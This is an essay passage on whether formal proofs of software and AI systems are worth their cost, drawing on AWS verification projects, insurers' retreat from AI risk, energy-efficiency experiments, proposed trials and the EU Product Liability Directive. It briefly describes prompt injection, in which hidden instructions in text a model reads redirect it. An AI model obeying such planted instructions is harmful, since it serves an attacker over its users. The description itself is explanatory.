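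At least two people should rate every incident independently, because "would have prevented" is a matter of judgement. Suppose they rate 100 incidents and get these invented results:

| | Second rater: preventable | Second rater: not preventable |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: preventable | 8 | 6 |
| First rater: not preventable | 6 | 80 |

The raters agree on 88 incidents, which looks impressive. But each calls only 14 incidents preventable, so they would agree on about 76 by chance. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

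(0.88 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76) = 0.5.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so 0.5 is only moderate. The proofs would prevent 8% of incidents if we count only cases that both raters accept, and 20% if we count every case that either rater accepts. In the first worked example of a purchase, society gained from a proof when k was above 0.1. That threshold lies between 8% and 20%, so we could not tell from an audit with these results whether that proof was worth buying.

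Coverage should be measured by the amount of harm as well as the number of incidents. If all 100 incidents together cost £50m and the eight that both raters accept cost £2m, coverage is 8% by number but 4% by cost. If one of the eight was a £20m accident, coverage by cost is at least 40%. An audit should report both measures and show how much the cost figure depends on one or two large losses.

Raters should also record what kind of error caused each incident. Companies blamed several AI incidents in 2026 on misconfigured test environments. Proofs about a single component would miss such errors, but automated configuration checks might catch them. Those checks can use formal methods too, so raters would have to decide in advance whether to count them as proofs or as cheaper safeguards.

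Even a careful audit covers only past harm that was reported. Proofs that work prevent incidents, so products that already have good proofs will rarely appear in the sample. Very large accidents may also be missing because they are so rare. If most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters that have not happened yet, an audit could find low coverage for a proof that is worth buying, or high coverage for one that would not prevent those disasters.

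## What buyers and insurers who bear the losses choose

Besides incident records, we can judge what proofs are worth by what firms buy when they would pay for most of the harm themselves. For these firms s is close to 1, so externalities cannot explain why they would decline proofs. If they do decline, the proofs are probably not worth their price. If they buy proofs and other firms don't, the others may be declining because somebody else would suffer the harm.

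Only voluntary purchases are evidence that buyers value verification, because a firm subject to an aviation or security rule that requires it must verify its software even if it thinks the proof is worthless.

Firms may also buy proofs for reasons other than safety. If a proof brings some other gain G, such as faster software, a firm that bears all the harm buys it when b·k·H + G > C. Suppose a proof costs £1m, prevents £0.2m of harm and saves £1.2m in computing costs. The firm should buy it, but we would be wrong to conclude from the purchase that the proof prevents much harm.

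### Amazon's permission engine

AWS is a well-documented voluntary buyer of formal verification, although its own staff and contractors wrote most of the documents. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe spending four years replacing the company's authorization engine with a version they had proved correct. The engine decides whether each request may use a customer's data. It protects more than 200 services and handles over a billion requests a second.

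A mistake in the engine could expose many customers at once. Those customers would bear some of the harm, but AWS would probably lose a lot of business, so s should be fairly high. Chakarov and colleagues give engineering reasons for the project, not legal ones. After the old engine had been in use for about a decade, they found it hard to be confident that complex changes to it were safe.

No published standard defined what the engine should do, so the team worked out a specification from the old code and its documentation. They then proved 52 statements about the specification, for example that a rule forbidding a request always overrides any rule allowing it. The program has 2,751 lines, and the specification and proofs have 11,570. Writing all of this took a third of the effort, building a tool to translate the result into Java took another third, and testing took the rest. A client who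 budgeted only for writing and proving the program would therefore have planned for about a third of the work.

The tests found errors that the proofs could not. The team had left milliseconds out of dates and times to keep the proofs simple, but the old engine used them, so the two engines sometimes made different decisions. The team ran both engines on real requests and corrected the new one through eight versions, until the two agreed on a quadrillion (10¹⁵) requests. They launched the new engine in early 2024 and report no incidents.

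The new engine is three times as fast as the old one. Some of that speed came from rewriting the program, which could have been done without proofs. But the proofs also let engineers try further optimisations, and they observed no errors as a result. Formal methods can also speed up releases. AWS says on its security blog that a formal specification of another system gave engineers the confidence to update it every one or two months, instead of three or four times a year.

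Both gains belong in G, and G is unusually large at AWS because it handles so many requests. If the new engine saved £1 for every billion requests (an invented figure), AWS would save about £31.5m a year. A firm with a thousandth of the traffic would save £31,500 and might need just as many proofs. AWS's decision is good evidence that the whole project was worth its cost to AWS, but we can't tell whether the reduction in harm alone would have justified it.

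### Encryption and isolation

The encryption code that Galois verified for AWS had a much better specification from the start. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Dodds, Launchbury and Magill argue that such code suits proof because published standards define what it must do, it is limited in size, it has clear interfaces, it rarely changes, and its failures are severe. Two of the three work for Galois, which sells these proofs, but most of the software Galois might hope to verify doesn't meet their criteria.

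Galois sets up its proofs to rerun whenever the code changes. In one project they had been rerunning for more than four years, through hundreds of changes, according to *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography*. So upkeep costs less than a buyer might fear, at least for stable code. The proofs generally don't cover the libraries the verified code depends on or the software that calls it. They may also assume that the compiler is correct and that nobody attacks the chip.

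Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that AWS engineers also sped up RSA, a common encryption method, by up to 94% on one of the company's own processors. The team then proved that the faster code was still correct. Cloud computers spend a large share of their time on encryption, so the speedup could save AWS a lot of money even if the old code had no bugs.

AWS's newest large proof concerns its hypervisor, the software that lets several customers' virtual machines share one physical computer. Saidi, a vice president at AWS, says in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the company has proved that a small component of the hypervisor stops unauthorised parties from reading or changing a customer's private data. The proofs cover starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and AWS plans to extend them to the component's other major parts. They assume that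 the hardware and the compiler work correctly.

AWS guards against some dangers with a design rule. Two programs on the same processor can sometimes learn each other's secrets through the memory they share, even if neither can read the other's data directly. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that the company never lets two customers' virtual machines share a processor's fastest memory, so this kind of leak cannot occur.

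AWS also checks the access rules that its customers write. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Zelkova, a tool that turns these rules into formulas and looks for mistakes, such as giving the public access to private files. Checking for public access requires a formal definition of "public". One of Zelkova's criteria is whether a rule admits more than a set number of internet addresses, according to *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024). If the limit were 1,000, a rule that admitted 999 strangers' addresses would pass unless another criterion caught it.

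### What Amazon leaves unproved

Brooker and Desai, writing from inside AWS, say that proofs can be worth the significant investment at critical security boundaries, such as authorization and virtualization. AWS uses cheaper methods for much of its other software. Its storage engineers check simplified models of their designs and run many random tests. Before the 2024 Prime Day sale, engineers for Amazon's shopping site ran 733 experiments, deliberately causing faults to see whether the systems recovered.

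Some expensive failures do not fit the usual kinds of proof. After a surge in traffic, for example, programs can repeat failed requests so often that a cloud service stays overloaded even when the surge has passed. Brooker and Desai call such failures one of the most important causes of cloud outages, and AWS increasingly studies them with simulations. AWS loses money and customers in an outage, so a low s does not convincingly explain the absence of a proof.

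The developers of Cedar, the AWS language in which the refund gateway's rules are written, proved properties of a formal version of it but did not prove that the program customers use matches that version. Instead, they feed both versions random inputs and compare the results. Chakarov and colleagues say that this gives less assurance than the method they used for AWS's own engine, a similar component. AWS has plenty of proof experts, so it probably settled for tests because a full proof did not seem worth the extra cost. The $500 limit therefore depends partly on a program that AWS has tested but not fully proved.

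AWS's choices support the intermediate view that proofs are worth buying for some components. They are weak evidence about smaller firms, which lack AWS's traffic and experts. Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* acknowledges that formal verification is still rare on large commercial software projects.

### Chips and smart contracts

Chip makers have lost a lot of money from a single mistake. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions, because a table built into the chip was missing entries. Intel offered to replace the chips and took a charge of $475m. A proof that removed a 5% chance of another such loss would be worth about $24m to the company.

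Intel and its rival AMD went on to use formal proofs for the arithmetic circuits in their processors. *Isabelle/HOL*, an introduction to the proof software that AWS used for its hypervisor, dates the verification of hardware designs and arithmetic algorithms to the 1990s. Division is well suited to proof because an international standard fixes the correct answer for every pair of numbers and rarely changes. Mistakes in circuits also cost more than mistakes in most software, because a manufacturer can't easily correct a circuit after selling it.

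A correct divider does not make the whole chip safe. Proofs about arithmetic could not have prevented Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws researchers disclosed in 2018 that let a program work out secret data from tiny differences in timing.

Smart contracts are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, so a mistake in one can lose money immediately. In 2016 an attacker took more than $50m in cryptocurrency from an investment fund called The DAO by withdrawing money repeatedly before the program updated its records. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain that The DAO ran on, later paid for proofs about the contract that collects the deposits securing the network. That contract is short, does one job and was never meant to change, much like the encryption code at AWS.

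When a smart contract fails, the people who lose the money are often depositors rather than developers, so a developer's s may be well below 1. This makes smart contracts a less clear test than they appear. Fast, public losses probably do more to correct b, since everyone can see what a bug costs.

Thieves can steal funds even when a smart contract has no flaws. In 2025 they stole about $1.5bn from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by tampering with what its staff saw when they approved a transfer. A proof that the contract carries out approved transfers correctly would not have prevented the theft.

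### What AI companies prove about their own products

AWS has applied its experience with formal methods to AI, but has proved much less there. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) called the company the "first and only major cloud provider" to build automated reasoning into its generative AI products. AWS promised that the checks would verify "definitively" that a chatbot's answers comply with a customer's rules.

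The user guide, however, lists several limits. The checks do not protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads. They do not detect off-topic answers, they work only in American English, and they may run out of time on rules that involve exponents. They also slow the chatbot down, and customers pay for every check, whatever the result. AWS recommends using them with ordinary content filters.

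AWS therefore offers to check statements against written rules and does not claim that the language model is safe. Anthropic's published proofs likewise cover other people's software libraries, not Claude's behaviour. Neither company could prove one of its large models safe with present tools, and that difficulty could explain the lack of such proofs just as well as a low opinion of their value could.

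AI developers also do not bear most of the losses they might cause. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reports that OpenAI's standard contract limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Other developers offer comparable terms. If a customer pays £100,000 a year and a fault costs it £5m, the developer owes at most 2% of the loss.

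The indemnities that some developers give their customers are a limited exception. According to CSIS, they cover intellectual property claims but not injuries, discrimination, defamation or AI-driven cyberattacks. Corporate customers therefore bear more of the harm than the earlier evidence about unlimited indemnities suggested, so we learn little from a developer's failure to buy proofs. A large bank or hospital that deploys AI bears more of its own losses, so its decision to buy or refuse an output checker would be better evidence.

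### Insurers leave AI out

Insurers should care about any safeguard that reduces the claims they pay. If a proof cuts a client's expected claims by £3m, an insurer could take up to £3m off the premium and be no worse off. The client might then buy a proof it would otherwise have refused. The insurer would still ignore harm that nobody can make the client pay for.

Insurance could also reduce free riding. In the earlier example, a world model of an electrical grid cost £5m and saved each of ten operators £1m, so no operator would pay for it alone. If the savings came from fewer insurance claims and one insurer covered all ten operators, the insurer would save £10m and could pay for the model itself. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, makes the same argument about fire: a company that insures a whole street has a reason to protect every house, while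 one homeowner has little reason to protect the neighbours' houses. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but he did the underlying research before joining and without its funding.

Many insurers are instead seeking to exclude AI from their policies. Most existing business policies were written before generative AI became common and are generally assumed to cover it. In January 2026, a standard clause excluding generative AI from general liability insurance took effect in the United States. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that applied to exclude AI in 2026, and cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may never use their exclusions, and AIG says it has no current plans to use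 its own.

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, published a comparison of 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance, adapted from work by the broker Aon. Insurers covered 13 of the 112 combinations, offered limited cover for nine and excluded 90. An insurer that excludes AI losses gains nothing when a client's AI becomes safer, so it has no reason to reward the client for verifying it.

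Insurers are retreating from AI risks even though many companies want cover. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. More than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. CSIS blames the retreat on a shortage of information. Insurers often don't know which models their clients use or whether the safeguards they describe exist. They also fear that a fault in one popular model could cause thousands of claims at once.

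### The new policies

A few insurers offer AI cover. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays out if a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers losses from errors and poor performance up to $25m per client, and AIUC offers up to $50m. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

These insurers assess their clients in different ways. Munich Re itself evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance, while Beazley asks clients structured questions about how they manage AI. AIUC is developing technical standards, audits and models of risk, according to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, and Trout was a consultant to it at the time, so all three had a financial interest in persuading readers that insurers can make AI safer.

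None of these conditions is a formal proof. An insurer could still consider a proof privately when it sets a premium, so the absence of proofs from the published conditions does not show that a client with one pays the full price.

The limits on these policies also weaken the insurer's incentive. Like a judgment-proof firm, an insurer whose policy pays at most $50m gains nothing from a proof that reduces the damage from a huge accident but still leaves it above $50m. Even OpenAI reportedly has only about $300m of cover for AI risks, though it faces multibillion-dollar claims.

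### What cyber insurance never built

Cyber insurance is the nearest precedent, and it is not encouraging for sellers of proofs. CSIS finds that the market matured over about 20 years without building the means to verify clients' security. Insurers set prices but did little to make clients safer. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, imposed shallow security requirements, and enforced them inconsistently.

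Trout is more optimistic. He says cyber insurers have recently begun to scan their clients' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain protections, such as a second form of identification at login. Both accounts can be right, since the scanning is new and the protections are cheap and easy for an insurer to check. Insurers are still far from reading a proof about a hypervisor.

Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. Insurers can stay profitable by charging according to a client's size and industry, even if they know little about its security. Suppose two similar firms each pay a premium of £100,000 a year. One has a proof and expected claims of £60,000, while the other has no proof and expected claims of £140,000. The insurer breaks even without knowing which is which. A rival could offer the safer firm a discount of at most £40,000 without losing money. But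 if an expert charges £50,000 to assess the proof, the rival would lose money even with no discount. Neither insurer therefore offers one, although the proof prevents £80,000 of claims a year.

### Reasons for a missing discount

If insurers give no discount for proofs, the reason may be that proofs prevent few of the losses insurers pay for. CSIS lists four cases to show how widely AI losses vary. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misinformed a customer. The engineering firm Arup lost $25m to criminals who used a fake video of its executives. Google faces a $110m defamation claim over AI-written summaries, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn in a copyright case. A checker that compared the chatbot's answers with the airline's written policy might have prevented the Air Canada loss, by far the smallest, but it would not have prevented the Arup or Anthropic losses.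 These well-known cases are not a random sample, but they would give an insurer little reason to favour clients with proofs.

Insurers may also have too few past losses to work out what a proof is worth. Verified AI products are rare, so an insurer can't compare the claims of firms with and without them. Trout thinks people exaggerate this problem. He notes that by the 1970s nuclear insurers with very little data had estimated one serious incident every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report at the time had estimated one every 20,000 years. But reactors change slowly, whereas a client may replace its AI model several times during a policy.

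Or insurers may be unable to read proofs. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 market participants in 2025 and commented that it is not always clear whether a client uses AI in its ordinary business. An insurer that doesn't know this is unlikely to employ someone who can judge a specification.

Only the first of these reasons supports rational rejection. The other two are information problems, and the proof might still be worth more than it costs. The reason may differ between proofs. Checking a world model of a power grid would take an insurer a lot of expert time, but a spending limit is easy to understand. Suppose 10,000 insured firms use the same model, and each has a proof that its AI agent cannot pay out more than £10,000 a day. If the model failed at every firm at once, the firms could lose at most £100m in total through those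 payments on the first day. Insurers say they fear this sort of simultaneous loss. If they covered it and still gave no credit for such a simple proof, their inability to understand the proof would be a less plausible explanation.

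## Tests that could tell the two explanations apart

Economists have studied a similar puzzle in household energy use. Engineers have calculated for decades that insulation, better furnaces and efficient light bulbs would save households more than they cost, yet many households don't buy them. The usual explanations are market failures, such as buyers lacking information or landlords having little reason to invest when tenants pay the heating bills. But the products may also save less than the engineers claim. Experiments have partly answered the question, and similar ones would work for verified AI.

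### Insulating homes in Michigan

The American government's Weatherization Assistance Program pays for insulation, draught-proofing and new furnaces in low-income homes. An auditor first enters details of the house into a computer model, and the programme pays only for improvements whose predicted savings at least cover their cost. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) tested these predictions with a sample of 34,161 households in Michigan.

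The researchers could not stop eligible households from joining the programme, so they encouraged about a quarter of the sample, chosen at random, to apply. Canvassers visited and telephoned these households and helped them with the paperwork. About 6% of the encouraged households had the work done, compared with about 1% of the others.

Fowlie and colleagues compared the whole encouraged group with the whole control group, rather than participants with everyone else, because a family might apply just when it expects to use more energy. They attributed the difference in energy use between the groups to the extra 5% of households that took part. If average use in the encouraged group were 1% lower, for example, those extra households must have cut their use by about 20% on average (1% ÷ 0.05). The actual estimate was also about 20%, far less than the model had predicted.

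| Average per household | Value |
|---|---|
| Predicted savings over the life of the improvements | $9,810 |
| Estimated actual savings | $2,349 |
| Cost of the improvements | $4,585 |

The table slightly exaggerates the model's error. The model discounted future savings at 3% a year, while the estimate of actual savings matches a rate of about 6%. At 3%, the actual savings would be worth about $2,900, which is still much less than the cost.

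Fowlie and colleagues think the model was the most likely reason that savings fell short of its predictions. It overestimated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25%, and a home that uses less gas has less to save. They also checked whether families had used the savings to keep their homes warmer, but thermometer readings in 688 homes showed no significant difference in temperature.

The investment was not worthwhile even after counting an externality, the benefit to other people of lower pollution. If households had paid for the work themselves, they would have earned an average return of −2.3% a year over 16 years. Adding the value of lower pollution raises this to 0.1%. But part of each household's saving is money it no longer contributes towards pipes and power lines, so other customers have to make up the difference. After correcting for that, the return to society is −7.8%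 a year.

In the study, the work was free to households and would have saved them about $233 a year, so many probably lost out by not taking part. Applying was a lot of trouble, and some may not have believed the offer. The study therefore does not show that households stayed out because they knew the returns were poor. People can turn down a bad investment for reasons unrelated to its quality, so asking them why they refused would not tell us whether it was worth making.

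A vendor can easily overestimate the harm that a proof prevents, just as the model overestimated the gas a house could save. This happens when the vendor overestimates how often an AI agent would break a rule without the proof, so somebody has to measure the harm with and without it.

### Telling people what light bulbs cost

*Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) tested whether poor information explains why Americans bought so few compact fluorescent bulbs. These bulbs use a quarter of the electricity of traditional ones and last about eight times as long, but in 2010 they filled only 28% of the household sockets that could take them.

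In an online experiment, 1,533 people received $10 each and chose between one fluorescent bulb and four traditional ones at 15 different combinations of prices. Most made these choices twice, before and after reading some information. The researchers then carried out one choice at random, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. A randomly chosen group learned that eight years of light costs $56 with traditional bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one. The others read facts about the bulb market unrelated to running costs.

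The cost information raised what people would pay for the fluorescent bulb by an average of $2.30. When the two packages cost the same, it raised the share choosing the fluorescent bulb by 12 percentage points, to about 77%, while the rest still chose traditional bulbs.

Allcott and Taubinsky ran a second experiment with 1,087 customers in four large home-improvement stores. They randomly assigned some customers to receive information about running costs and, separately, some to receive an extra 20% discount on fluorescent bulbs, worth about $0.63 a bulb. The discount raised the share of buyers who chose fluorescent bulbs by about 10 percentage points. The information had no detectable effect, perhaps because displays in the stores already covered energy costs.

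The researchers varied information and price separately, so they could tell which one changed people's choices. If a vendor offered hospitals a workshop on formal verification together with a free trial and sales rose, it could not tell whether the workshop or the free trial caused the increase.

The online experiment also shows why researchers should record what people are willing to pay, as well as what they buy. When prices were about equal, information raised sales of the fluorescent bulb by as much as a $0.94 discount would have. But the people closest to switching raised their valuations by $2.11 on average. Sales figures alone would have understated how much their lack of information mattered by more than half.

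Allcott and Taubinsky estimate that poor information could justify a subsidy of about $3 a bulb, but not a ban on traditional bulbs, because a ban would hurt the many people who still preferred them. This calculation leaves out pollution, and a ban is the better policy under some of their alternative assumptions.

### Kenyan farmers who decline hybrid maize

Trials in Kenya found that hybrid maize and fertiliser raise yields and profits by 40% to 100%, but many farmers plant ordinary maize. They are not simply unaware of hybrids, since about 90% of the households in a large survey had used them at some time, and had first planted them 19 years earlier on average. Suri (2009), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, used this survey to examine whether some farmers gain less from hybrids than others.

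The survey ran from 1996 to 2004, and at least 30% of households switched to or from hybrid maize between one round and the next. Suri used these households' yields with each kind of seed, and the yields of farmers who never switched, to estimate what different farmers would gain from hybrid seed. The returns in the table leave out some costs, such as travelling to a distant supplier.

| Farmers | Estimated return from hybrid maize | Choice |
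|---|---|---|
| A small group far from seed and fertiliser suppliers | About 150% | Do not plant it |
| A larger group | Lower, but still high | Always plant it |
| Farmers on the margin | About zero | Switch back and forth |

Anyone who studied only the regular users would wrongly expect farmers on the margin to gain a lot, and would miss that the farmers with the highest returns never planted the seed. Suri concludes that most of these decisions were rational, because the farmers with the most to gain also had the highest costs. This evidence is weaker than an experiment's because it depends on a statistical model and on assumptions about why farmers switch, which may be wrong.

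For the same reason, AWS's good results with its verified authorization engine are a poor guide to other firms, some of which may resemble the remote farmers. A small maker of drug pumps, for example, might prevent a lot of harm with a proof and still be right to decline it, because it would have to hire specialists it cannot easily find. If those specialists became cheaper to hire, the firm should change its mind.

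### What each explanation predicts

Similar tests for AI would need to distinguish between kinds of market failure, because an experiment that reveals one may miss another. The table gives predictions for rational rejection and for the two kinds of market failure that are easiest to test.

| Test | Buyers escape much of the harm (s is low) | Buyers underrate proofs (b is low) | Buyers are right to decline (k is low) |
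|---|---|---|---|
| Explain to randomly chosen buyers what a proof covers | Little change in what they will pay | They will pay more | Little change, or they will pay less |
| Provide free proofs for randomly chosen deployments | Harm falls by more than the proofs cost | Harm falls by more than the proofs cost | Harm falls by less than the proofs cost |
| Make firms pay for more of the harm | Firms buy more proofs | Smaller change, until buyers understand proofs | Firms buy cheaper safeguards instead |
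| Wait for AI to make proofs cheaper | Uptake rises | Uptake rises | Uptake rises |

Providing free proofs is the most informative test, because it measures whether the harm a proof prevents is worth more than the proof costs. The tests of information and liability can then show why firms turn down proofs worth having.

### Explaining a proof to buyers

Researchers could recruit hospitals, banks and shops that are considering deploying an AI agent. Each would state the most it would pay for a gateway with a proof. An independent engineer would then spend an hour with half of them, chosen at random, explaining the property, the assumptions and the failures the proof does not cover. The other half would spend an hour on an unrelated topic. All of them would then state again the most they would pay.

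The researchers would draw a price at random and sell the gateway at that price to every buyer who had offered at least that much. This would encourage honest answers, because buyers who offered less than the gateway was worth to them might miss a purchase they wanted, and those who offered more might have to pay too much.

If the average offer rises from £0.2m to £0.6m after the explanation and does not change in the other group, buyers had been seeing only a third of the proof's value to them, so b was about 0.33. If the average offer falls from £0.6m to £0.2m, buyers had been overrating the proof, and b was 3. If nothing changes, poor information is probably not the problem, but low coverage or harm to strangers could still explain the refusals.

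Allcott and Taubinsky also told some participants about the drawbacks of fluorescent bulbs, such as their mercury and slow warm-up, and found that this made little difference. The explanation given to buyers of proofs should still always include the drawbacks, because the main danger is that buyers overlook the caveats. Researchers could check that buyers have understood by asking whether a $500 limit would stop ten refunds of $499.

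If the explanation raised the share of firms buying a gateway from 10% to 20%, a trial would need about 200 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Asking for prices would probably require fewer firms. Even then, some informed buyers might decline by mistake, as many participants did when Erlei and colleagues showed them which AI systems were good.

### Giving proofs away

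To measure coverage, researchers could offer free proofs for randomly chosen deployments and record every loss for a few years. They would have to include losses to customers and strangers, which may not appear in the firm's accounts.

The trial should have three groups. One would carry on as before, one would get a gateway that engineers had tested in the ordinary way, and one would get the same gateway with a proof. Only the difference between the last two groups would be due to the proof. DARPA's helicopter tests had no such comparison.

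The less harm the proof prevents, the larger the trial must be. Suppose that 10% of deployments with the tested gateway have a serious incident each year, and all incidents cost the same. If the proof's coverage is 0.3, the rate falls to 7%, and a one-year trial would need about 1,350 deployments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If coverage is 0.05, the rate falls only to 9.5%, and each group would need about 55,000 deployments. A trial of realistic size could therefore confirm that coverage is high, but could not easily distinguish 0.05 from zero or from 0.1, the level at which the £1m proof in the earlier example breaks even.

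The trial would need to be much larger if many firms refused the proof. If half of the firms that are offered a proof decline it, the difference between the groups halves and the researchers need about four times as many deployments. If only 5% accept, they need about 400 times as many. Researchers should therefore recruit firms that have already agreed to accept a proof, though these may not be typical of the market.

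Two other problems could bias the result. Attackers who fail against verified systems may turn to firms in the other groups, which would make the proof look more valuable than it is. Firms given a proof may also keep better records and notice incidents they would once have missed, which would make the proof look less valuable than it is. Giving every group the same logging software would address this. The trial would also not measure the value of specifications that other firms reuse later (R), so researchers would have to estimate that separately.

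### Accidents too rare for a trial

A trial could show that a proof prevents little everyday harm but miss its value in preventing rare disasters. Suppose each deployment has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a £10bn disaster. The expected harm is £1m a year per deployment, so a proof that halved the risk would be worth £0.5m a year. If researchers followed 1,000 deployments for three years, there would be about a 74% chance that they saw no disaster and so recorded no benefit from preventing one.

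If the researchers saw no disasters, that would not show that the risk was negligible either. If none occurred in 3,000 deployment-years, they could say with 95% confidence only that the annual risk was below about 1 in 1,000, ten times the true risk in this example.

Near misses are more common. A gateway can record every forbidden action that an agent attempts, and researchers could study how many of them might have led to disaster. They could also hire attackers to try to break into verified and unverified versions of the same system. This would help measure how reliable the proof is, but not how often real attackers would try or how much damage they would do. For the largest accidents, researchers would still have to estimate H from a model. The Michigan study shows that such estimates can be badly wrong even for something as familiar as a house.

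### Europe's new liability law

A change in liability law can serve as a natural experiment, even though governments do not assign liability at random. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, entered into force in December 2024 and applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. Some may well miss the deadline, since France passed its law for the 1985 directive almost ten years late, in 1998.

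The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Individuals, but not companies, can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property not used only for work, and destroyed or corrupted data not used for work. Purely financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough for a claim by themselves.

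The law therefore raises s for some AI products and not for others. A firm whose software controls a drug pump or a delivery robot faces more liability, but an online shop whose agent pays out too many refunds does not, and neither would an airline whose chatbot gives bad advice about fares. For products that can injure people, the directive makes claims easier to win because courts can order a firm to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the firm refuses. Firms also cannot use a contract to take away an injured person's right to claim.

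Researchers could compare the two kinds of product before and after the law applies. These figures are invented:

| Products | With a proof in 2026 | With a proof in 2029 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can injure people | 4% | 11% | +7 points |
| Can only lose money | 3% | 6% | +3 points |

Cheaper proofs would probably affect both kinds, so the researchers would attribute only the extra 4 points to liability. Those extra purchases would be evidence of an earlier market failure, provided the buyers were not overrating the proofs. If a firm bears only part of the harm and still finds a proof worth its price, the proof is worth even more to society.

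If firms responded with more tests and monitoring but no more proofs, that would support rational rejection. If they changed nothing, the law might be too weak. For example, with H at £10m and k at 0.3, raising s from 0.2 to 0.3 makes a proof that costs £1m worth £0.9m to the firm, so the firm still declines it. Raising s to 0.4 makes the proof worth £1.2m, so the firm buys it.

Firms might also buy proofs mainly to impress a court, which would raise uptake without preventing much harm. Some may release products early to stay under the old rules, and others may insure themselves instead of making their products safer. Other EU rules on AI and cybersecurity are taking effect in the same period and could affect dangerous products more than harmless ones.

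Countries that adopt the new rules late would provide another comparison, though probably a weak one. A developer that sells throughout the EU faces the rules as soon as one large country adopts them, so it has little reason to wait for the rest. Comparing firms that sell in only one country would work better.

### Cheaper proofs

AI is already making some proofs much cheaper, as the verification of Signal's protocol for under $500 shows. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by a developer of the proof software Lean, describes another example. Anthropic's Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with little human guidance, then proved that compressing and decompressing a file of less than a gigabyte always returns the original.

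The essay gives no price for this work, and its author has an interest in promoting Lean, but anyone with the software can check the proof. The theorem has an obvious gap, since a program that never compressed anything would also satisfy it. The new version also had to pass the library's existing tests. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift from writing proofs to choosing properties that people care about.

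If sales rise as proofs get cheaper, it may be tempting to conclude that buyers had been right to refuse them at the old price. But a market failure can produce exactly the same sales. Both of these invented firms face an expected harm of £10m and judge proofs correctly:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (k) | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Share of harm the firm bears (s) | 0.2 | 1 |
| Value of the proof to the firm | £0.6m | £0.6m |
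| Value of the proof to society | £3m | £0.6m |

Both firms decline the proof at £1m and buy it at £0.5m. Firm A's refusal at £1m cost society £2m, while Firm B's was correct. Their sales records are identical because each firm considers only what the proof is worth to itself.

Making proofs free would not be enough to tell the two explanations apart. Most of the encouraged households in Michigan did not get their free insulation, and a firm with a free proof may still have to write a specification, train its staff and delay a product. AI is also changing how much harm is left for proofs to prevent. It could reduce that harm by improving ordinary testing, or increase it by making attackers stronger.

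Falling prices are more informative when researchers know who bears the harm. If firms that pay for their own accidents start buying at £0.9m, while firms whose accidents hurt strangers wait until the price falls to £0.2m, the difference may be due to s. But the two kinds of firm probably sell different products, so k and H may differ too. The EU directive avoids part of this problem because it changes how much of the harm a firm pays for while the firm and its product stay the same.

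## What each explanation implies for mandates

A proof mandate would make a formal proof a condition of deploying an AI system. A government could impose one without waiting for trials or new liability laws to settle whether firms are right to turn proofs down. The mandate would help if firms are rejecting proofs worth having, but if they are right to reject them, it would force them to pay for proofs that prevent little harm.

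### Chips that refuse unproved programs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the boldest proposal. Society would agree on safety standards for AI, and anyone selling sufficiently powerful hardware would have to ensure that it ran only programs carrying a proof that they met those standards. This technique, in which the machine checks a program's proof before running it, is called proof-carrying code, and the computer scientist George Necula developed it in the 1990s.

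Because the chip does the checking, enforcement would not depend on inspectors or courts. Publishing a model's weights would not evade the rule, since anyone who downloaded them would still need a chip to run them. But existing chips do not make this check, so the rule would take full effect only as new chips replaced them.

Tegmark and Omohundro want stricter specifications for riskier systems. They would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move to the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. They consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify, so they expect the powerful systems that comply to be ordinary code. AI would discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as code with a proof. Nobody has done this for a large chatbot. A mandate applied today would either keep chatbots off the new chips or let them run with proofs of something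 trivial.

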